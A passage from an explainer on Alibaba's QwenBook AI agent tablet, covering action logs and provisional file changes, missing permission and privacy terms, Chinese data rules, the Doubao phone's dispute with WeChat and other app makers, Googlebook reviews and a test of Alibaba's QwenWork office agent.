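A record of actions requires nothing from the user while the agent works, but someone has to read it. Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complicated for people to check effectively. They are more useful after a problem is discovered, for finding out what happened. QClaw, a similar agent from Tencent, keeps a history of its actions and tries to block risky ones, although Tencent warns that the blocking "may not catch every scenario." A detailed log also creates another store of private information, especially if it includes screenshots.

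Users may benefit more from being able to undo the agent's changes than from reading about them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps changes provisional until the user accepts them and prompts the user for access to more files only when a task needs it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often.

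This would suit QwenBook's overnight work. In the morning, the sales manager could find a finished memo and a list of changed files, and accept or reject the changes before they became permanent. It wouldn't help with an email already sent or a password already leaked, so those actions still need approval beforehand.

### What Alibaba has published about permissions and data

As far as public sources show, Alibaba hasn't published QwenBook's permission settings or privacy terms. 爱范儿's account of the design covers the stored record, the background environment and how work is divided between the tablet and the cloud, but not which actions would need the user's approval. Alibaba may well have built such controls. Companies often publish these terms only when a product goes on sale, and the machine in Hangzhou was a prototype.

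When QwenBook sends a task to a cloud model, the text needed for that task leaves the tablet. Alibaba hasn't explained how long its servers would keep the text, whether Alibaba could train on it, or whether a company could restrict QwenBook to the local model. The same questions apply to the stored record and to files on a cloud computer. The answers could matter more to a law firm or a hospital than the agent's benchmark scores.

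### Chinese rules on personal data and AI services

China's general data laws would apply to QwenBook even where they don't mention agents. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a legal basis for handling personal information, such as consent, and limits collection to the minimum needed for the purpose. Companies that rely on consent need separate consent for sensitive information, such as medical records or financial accounts. If an employer had Alibaba process such data on its behalf, the two would have to agree on the purpose, the duration and the protective measures.

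China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require companies that offer it to the public to protect users' inputs and usage records. The companies may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user.

These requirements are harder to apply to an agent that reads the whole screen. A chatbot receives the paragraph a user pastes in, but an agent looking for a delivery date in a mailbox may also see a colleague's sick note without the colleague's consent. QwenBook's lasting record is also hard to square with the requirements, because it is meant to keep information that might be useful later, while companies must by law collect only what they need for a stated purpose.

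According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the Doubao phone, which has a built-in ByteDance agent, prompted Chinese legal scholars and technologists to debate how regulators should handle such risks. They disagree about who owns the data on a person's device and who should decide what an agent may do with it. Commercial interests complicate the debate because a company that keeps agents out of its app protects both its users' data and its own traffic.

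## Experience with comparable products

People have bought a phone and several laptops built on ideas similar to QwenBook's, and office workers in China have tried Alibaba's own agent on ordinary computers.

### The Doubao phone

The Doubao phone is the closest precedent for building an agent into an Android device's operating system. Doubao is the AI assistant of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the phone is made by Nubia, a brand of the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. Unlike users of an office tablet, its users mostly want the agent to shop, book and send messages in other companies' apps, whereas Alibaba's team is writing most of QwenBook's office programs itself.

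ByteDance released a preview version of its Doubao phone on December 1, 2025. It cost 3,499 yuan, and the first batch of about 30,000 phones sold out the same day, according to 银杏科技's *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (2026). The phone's assistant operated other apps by reading the screen and simulating taps. In an example from 虎嗅, a user asks for something from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. The assistant opens the app, picks a product and presses the payment button, and the user only has to enter a password.

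Two days later, WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, began warning users about an abnormal login environment and logging them out. Agricultural Bank of China's app and other financial apps also displayed warnings. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, and on December 5, DoNews reported further limits on its use in finance and some games.

Of 23 major apps, eight eventually restricted the phone. Users couldn't log in to Taobao, the payment app Alipay, the delivery service Meituan, the shopping app Pinduoduo or the ticket seller Maoyan. They could log in to WeChat, the map app Amap and the ticket seller Damai, but the assistant couldn't operate them. Alibaba, which is now developing QwenBook, owns Taobao, Amap and Damai, and its affiliate Ant Group owns Alipay, so the two companies accounted for four of the eight restrictions.

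Nubia and ByteDance controlled the phone's system but still couldn't prevent app makers from blocking the agent. An operating system can let an agent press any button, but the user's account, messages and orders are on the app maker's servers, so the app maker can end the session whenever it suspects that software is pressing the buttons.

### Tencent's objection and Doubao's reply

Tencent's chairman and chief executive, Ma Huateng, criticised the Doubao phone at the company's annual meeting on January 26, 2026. Ma compared its method to cheating software and said that recording users' screens and sending the recordings to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible. Doubao replied that the assistant used only the functions it needed, with the user's explicit permission, and that its cloud service neither stored the data nor trained models on it.

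Doubao and Ma could both be right, since Doubao's promise covers what happens to the images after they arrive, while Ma objected to sending them at all. Outsiders can't easily verify that a company stores nothing. A user who lets the assistant read a group chat is also deciding for everyone else in the group.

Tencent also had commercial reasons to object. In June it began testing an assistant inside WeChat that can operate the app's functions and open the mini-programs other businesses run there. LatePost's *新豆包手机备货数十万台，AI不再硬操作头部应用* (2026) concludes that the dispute over how AI may control a phone is mainly about power between companies and only secondarily about technology or privacy. That fits the behaviour of Tencent and Alibaba, which both have assistants to protect, but it is less convincing for banks, which have to guard against automated access whoever is behind it.

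### The consumer version and the apps that refused

By July, ByteDance was preparing a second phone and had raised its planned stock to several hundred thousand. The phone, Nubia's NaviX Ultra, went on sale on September 16 for around 6,000 yuan. According to 金错刀's *6000块的“豆包手机”，把苹果隔空打破防了* (2026), more than 370,000 people had reserved one on the shopping site JD.com before they knew the price. That is more than twelve times the first batch, but reservations made without a price are better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to pay.

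The new assistant could still tap through apps as a beta function, but ByteDance added a set of rules, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). According to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), developers can use it to forbid all automation or only certain actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. A 30-day notice period began on September 14.

| What the developer has told ByteDance | During the notice period | Afterwards |
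|---|---|---|
| The assistant may operate the app | It operates the app | It operates the app |
| Nothing | It stays out | ByteDance gradually allows it in, depending on the app's risk level |
| The assistant may not operate the app | It stays out | It stays out |

The middle row matters most for small developers. Large companies had strong reasons to reply, but many small developers never will. ByteDance treated their silence as refusal for 30 days and as eventual consent after that.

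A reporter for 每日经济新闻, a Chinese business newspaper, tried the phone on the day it went on sale. The assistant couldn't post, order a meal or shop inside WeChat, Meituan, Taobao or the social network Xiaohongshu, but it used ByteDance's own apps without trouble. Later that month, some owners couldn't stay logged in to Tencent's game *Honor of Kings*. They presumably also wanted the phone for playing games by hand, so the built-in agent made an ordinary function worse for them.

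The notice period ended on October 14, and ByteDance published the names of the apps its Doubao phone assistant would not operate. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, counts 151, of which 65 belong to Tencent and companies linked to it and 23 to Alibaba and its affiliates. On the same day, the Beijing newspaper 新京报 counted 153, and 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026) gave 155. The exact number matters little, because the refusals cover the apps that people in China use for chatting, paying, shopping and ordering food. Owners can still use all of these apps by hand.

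吕 explains the refusals by type of app. Messaging services worry about private conversations, shops about who is responsible for a mistaken order, banks about identity checks, and game companies about cheating. The AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the assistant Kimi, also refused. They compete with Doubao for the same users, and an outside agent operating their apps would turn them into suppliers.

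Two of the apps that refused are directly relevant to QwenBook. One is WPS, the office suite that Kingsoft is connecting to Alibaba's tablet, so Kingsoft apparently doesn't object to all agents. It may prefer an agent that calls agreed functions to one that taps through its screens, or it may have better terms with Alibaba. The other is the Qwen app, which *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* (李, 2026) lists among Alibaba's refusals. Alibaba would therefore have little ground to object if Tencent and ByteDance kept QwenBook's agent out of their office messengers.

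Developers can still refuse screen automation at any time, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手屏幕自动化协议公示期满，放开权限，阿里腾讯系App拒绝* (2026), so ByteDance could lose access to an app that users already rely on. 新京报 reported that some buyers had already complained that many common apps didn't work properly on the phone.

ByteDance can also sell things without needing a phone or anyone's permission, by building the shop into Doubao. 廖 (2026), in *抽佣10% 7折补贴券…豆包电商的第一笔账怎么算？*, describes this business as it was in November, when it charged a 10% commission and offered coupons for 30% off. Doubao accounted for about 5% of sales at a fair number of shops on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app.

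### Googlebook

Google's Googlebooks are laptops, so they resemble QwenBook more in software than in shape. Google combined Android with the desktop windows, browser and Linux tools of ChromeOS, its older laptop system. If QwenBook also uses Android, as staff told IT之家, both companies have to make phone software comfortable at a desk. Dell, Lenovo, HP, Acer and Asus make the machines for Google. *Google's pitch for Googlebooks* (Ingraham, 2026) reported that pre-orders opened on September 21 for delivery from October 4, with starting prices from $899 to $1,299.

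Some of the hardware is similar too. 爱范儿 describes a "G" key on the keyboard and a light strip that shows what the AI is doing, much like QwenBook's AI key and second screen. But Google relies on established laptop designs and focuses mostly on letting people move between an Android phone and a computer. Alibaba wants the operating system to be where the agent works, which 爱范儿 considers more imaginative and harder.

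Gemini, Google's AI model, can read a Googlebook's screen and suggest a next step or carry out a series of tasks. Google calls these functions Gemini Intelligence on both phones and laptops. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* gives one of Google's examples, in which the agent reads a course syllabus in Gmail and puts the required books in a shopping cart. The agent starts only when the user tells it to, and the user has to confirm any purchase.

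Priday (2026) tried all five Googlebook models before the launch and, in *I spent two hours with Googlebooks*, called them exciting machines for productive work. Reviewers who had more time were more critical. After more than a week, Li (2026), in *Googlebook OS review*, saw the beginnings of a desktop system for people who grew up with Android phones, but called it a "rough first take." In *Lenovo Googlebook 15 Review*, Barr (2026) thought the $1,150 laptop would be fine with any other operating system, but found it limited for anything beyond browsing and email.

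Tom's Hardware's *Googlebooks from Dell, Lenovo, and HP tested* reached much the same verdict on three machines. The hardware was generally sound, although the batteries could have lasted longer, and the system felt like Android with some desktop features tacked on. Some of its AI functions were new, while others had already appeared on phones. In *Everything you need to know about Googlebooks*, Ingraham (2026) still thought at the end of October that the system needed a lot of work.

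Impressions from the two-hour visit and the longer tests differed, which is a good reason to discount the enthusiasm of people who tried QwenBook at a conference stand. The reviews are also a reason to be wary of first versions in general, since Google's system seemed unfinished at launch even though Google has a large app store and has developed Android and ChromeOS for well over a decade. Wuying has less experience with operating systems that run on the user's own device, and it plans to write at least six system apps.

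These complaints are mostly about the operating system, so they reveal little about how well Gemini works as an agent. A phone test, *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026), is more helpful. Singh had Gemini shop for groceries, order food and book rides on a Google phone, and found the experience imperfect but "quite futuristic." LatePost reports that Gemini can operate apps directly on the newest Pixel phones only for a few delivery, grocery and ride companies that have an agreement with Google. Singh's errands fall into these categories. The agent did useful work where app makers had agreed to give it access, and the Doubao phone mostly lacked such agreements.

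Google's closest equivalent to QwenBook's overnight work is Gemini Spark, an agent for longer tasks that doesn't require a Googlebook. It can use the browser on the user's computer or a separate one in Google's data centres. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, the agent can use the local browser to access sites where the user is signed in, but the computer must stay awake. A task in the remote browser can continue after the user closes the computer, but that browser is new, so the agent presumably has to log in again, as QwenBook's agent would on a cloud computer.

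### QwenWork

QwenWork, Alibaba's office agent, provides the closest evidence of how the company's models handle office tasks. In the public test that began in August, users could choose Qwen3.8-Max, one of the QwenBook prototype's two cloud models. The main difference from QwenBook is that QwenWork has no operating system designed around it.

*换台电脑数据就丢了？千问办公Qwen3.8的精致与局限* (AI唱反调, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, describes a weekend spent testing QwenWork. The tester uploaded six months of readership figures for an online publication, with a deliberate dip in April. QwenWork calculated every monthly change correctly, including April's fall of 35.5%, and drew charts that matched the data. It also asked what kind of report the tester wanted before writing one.

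QwenWork also estimated the number of followers by dividing reads by the open rate. January's 12,450 reads and 4.2% open rate gave about 296,000 followers, and June's figures gave about 305,000. QwenWork concluded that the publication had hardly gained any followers and that existing ones were opening it more often. This is useful if the open rate means reads divided by followers, as QwenWork assumed, but the tester noted that this isn't the standard definition for such publications. A manager who didn't know about the assumption could easily repeat the conclusion as fact.

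The tester then changed the number of reads for January to 20,000 and uploaded the spreadsheet again. QwenWork found its old report on the computer, recalculated everything and listed 11 measures that had changed. But it couldn't correct a web page it had already published with the old figures, so it made a second page and left both online. When the tester asked for a version of the updated report to paste into the publication, QwenWork formatted the old report, which still gave 12,450 reads for January.

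That last mistake is more worrying for an office than a wrong sum, because every figure was correct for its own version of the data and the page looked finished. The tester blamed the lack of a lasting link between a dataset and the documents made from it, which left the model to infer from the conversation which version was current. The sales manager in the earlier example, who had two sets of delivery figures, could get a wrong memo in the same way.

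Other problems had little to do with the model. To connect Google Calendar, the tester had to supply the location of a credentials file and follow instructions written for programmers. Finished documents went into a hidden folder on the computer, with no copy in the cloud. A weekly task would run only while the computer was awake, although Alibaba had advertised "always-on agents" that keep projects moving across time zones. That promise may apply to the cloud or company version.

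QwenBook is designed to address these weaknesses by keeping a record of projects, connecting programs through commands and continuing tasks while the machine sleeps. If the record linked each report to its spreadsheet, the agent could also identify which pages were out of date. But Alibaba could add cloud storage, simpler connections and cloud scheduling to QwenWork without a tablet. It may also have fixed some of the faults since the test, which took place in the first week of a public beta and covered one person's work with one small set of data.

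QwenWork's pricing may also indicate what QwenBook's agent will cost to use. Alibaba sells QwenWork through a subscription combined with credits, and offers four tiers of models for simple to difficult tasks. The same scheme would suit a device that switches between a fast model and a large one.

### Qwen Intelligence

Qwen Intelligence, Alibaba's package of models and agents for phone makers, resembles QwenBook less as a product but faces the same problem of access. Zhang names Honor's Magic9 series and Robot Phone as the first devices to use it, and Alibaba promises that the agents can reliably handle complex tasks across apps.

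An agent on an Honor phone can do only as much in another company's app as that company allows. LatePost describes an arrangement that Honor had made with WeChat by July. Honor's assistant interprets the user's request and passes it to WeChat, which sends the message or starts the call and reports the result. The assistant never sees WeChat's screen.

Using functions that Tencent provides is safer than simulated tapping and unlikely to break when the app's design changes, but it limits the agent to what Tencent has chosen to offer. An assistant that can send a WeChat message can't necessarily search last month's chats for a delivery date. If Qwen Intelligence works with WeChat in the same way, it will be able to carry out tasks across apps, as Alibaba promises, only as far as each app maker allows. According to LatePost, Apple has moved in a similar direction by asking developers to open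 particular actions to Siri instead of having Siri read their apps' screens.

QwenBook's commands would need the same consent from app makers. On phones, Alibaba decided to supply software to an established manufacturer, so it evidently doesn't think an AI company must make every device its agent runs on.

### The argument over making devices

Supporters of AI hardware expect people to stop operating their devices step by step. 娱乐资本论's *微信、支付宝会给豆包手机“开门”吗？* (2026) reports that Nubia's president, Ni Fei, said at a conference in July that phones would do things for people instead. A company that makes the device can give an agent the permissions and context it needs to do this without depending on a competitor's operating system.

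虎嗅 cites an estimate by LatePost that the chatbot Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026 and cost tens of millions a day to run. Chatbots on that scale need another source of income, and an agent that books trips and buys goods could earn commissions. *千问AI硬件* (徐, 2026), an article about Alibaba's new glasses and earphones, argues that Alibaba can accept little or no profit on the hardware if it ties customers to its services. Song Gang, a vice president in Alibaba's Qwen business, presented the devices as parts of one personal agent that recognizes the same user on all of them.

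虎嗅 understands this reasoning but doubts that it will persuade buyers. Because most people's data and purchases are in other companies' apps, the site considers a company's own AI tools a weak reason to buy a second device that otherwise works like the first. Novelty can also wear off. According to 徐, the head of glasses maker RayNeo said that AI glasses gained more than 200 new functions in 2025, but fewer than 6% of users kept using them long term.

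The Doubao phone showed that an agent needs two kinds of permission, which the argument about permissions treats as one. The maker of a device can let an agent read the screen, tap and open files, but only the owner of a service can let it use an account there. ByteDance had the device maker's permission through its partnership with Nubia, but this was of little use in WeChat or Taobao without permission from the owners of those services.

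Early in 2026, Alibaba connected its Qwen phone app to Taobao, Alipay, Amap and its travel service Fliggy so that users could order food or shop by talking to the app. Alibaba needed no special phone for this because it or its affiliate owned the services.

On desktop computers, an installed program can get even the first kind of permission if the user agrees. In November, Google gave its Gemini app this kind of control over Apple's Mac computers. Moon (2026), in *Google boosts Gemini's ability to do 'repetitive tasks' on its Mac app*, mentions listing items on eBay and filling out forms. Google released the agent for Macs even though it was already selling its own AI laptops. A dedicated device for an agent is therefore least necessary for office work, QwenBook's main purpose.

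The supporters' case about context is stronger. QwenWork had trouble with old and new figures because its records were poor. An operating system handles every file that a user opens or saves, so it could record which spreadsheet a report came from without relying on the model's memory. An ordinary program can do this only for its own documents. But nobody has yet shown that QwenBook's record would prevent such mistakes, and it would still lack any data that stays inside Tencent's or ByteDance's services.

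Figures on how people use AI are mixed evidence for QwenBook. 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026) summarises a report by QuestMobile, a research firm that tracks app use in China. The report finds that two kinds of product are winning: system-level assistants that can finish a task, and independent apps that do everything within their own services. The success of system-level assistants is encouraging for QwenBook, but people already open the Doubao and DeepSeek apps more than 65 times a month on average, on devices they own.

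Companies may be easier to win over than individual buyers, because an employer can decide that everyone will use DingTalk and WPS, while one person can't move all their friends off WeChat. In an office that already uses DingTalk and WPS, QwenBook's agent could reach much of the mail, files and chats, which would weaken the critics' main objection. But Alibaba is also building QwenWork into DingTalk for these offices, on the computers and phones their staff already have. To sell them a tablet as well, Alibaba would have to show that the agent finishes more work on it than on those devices.
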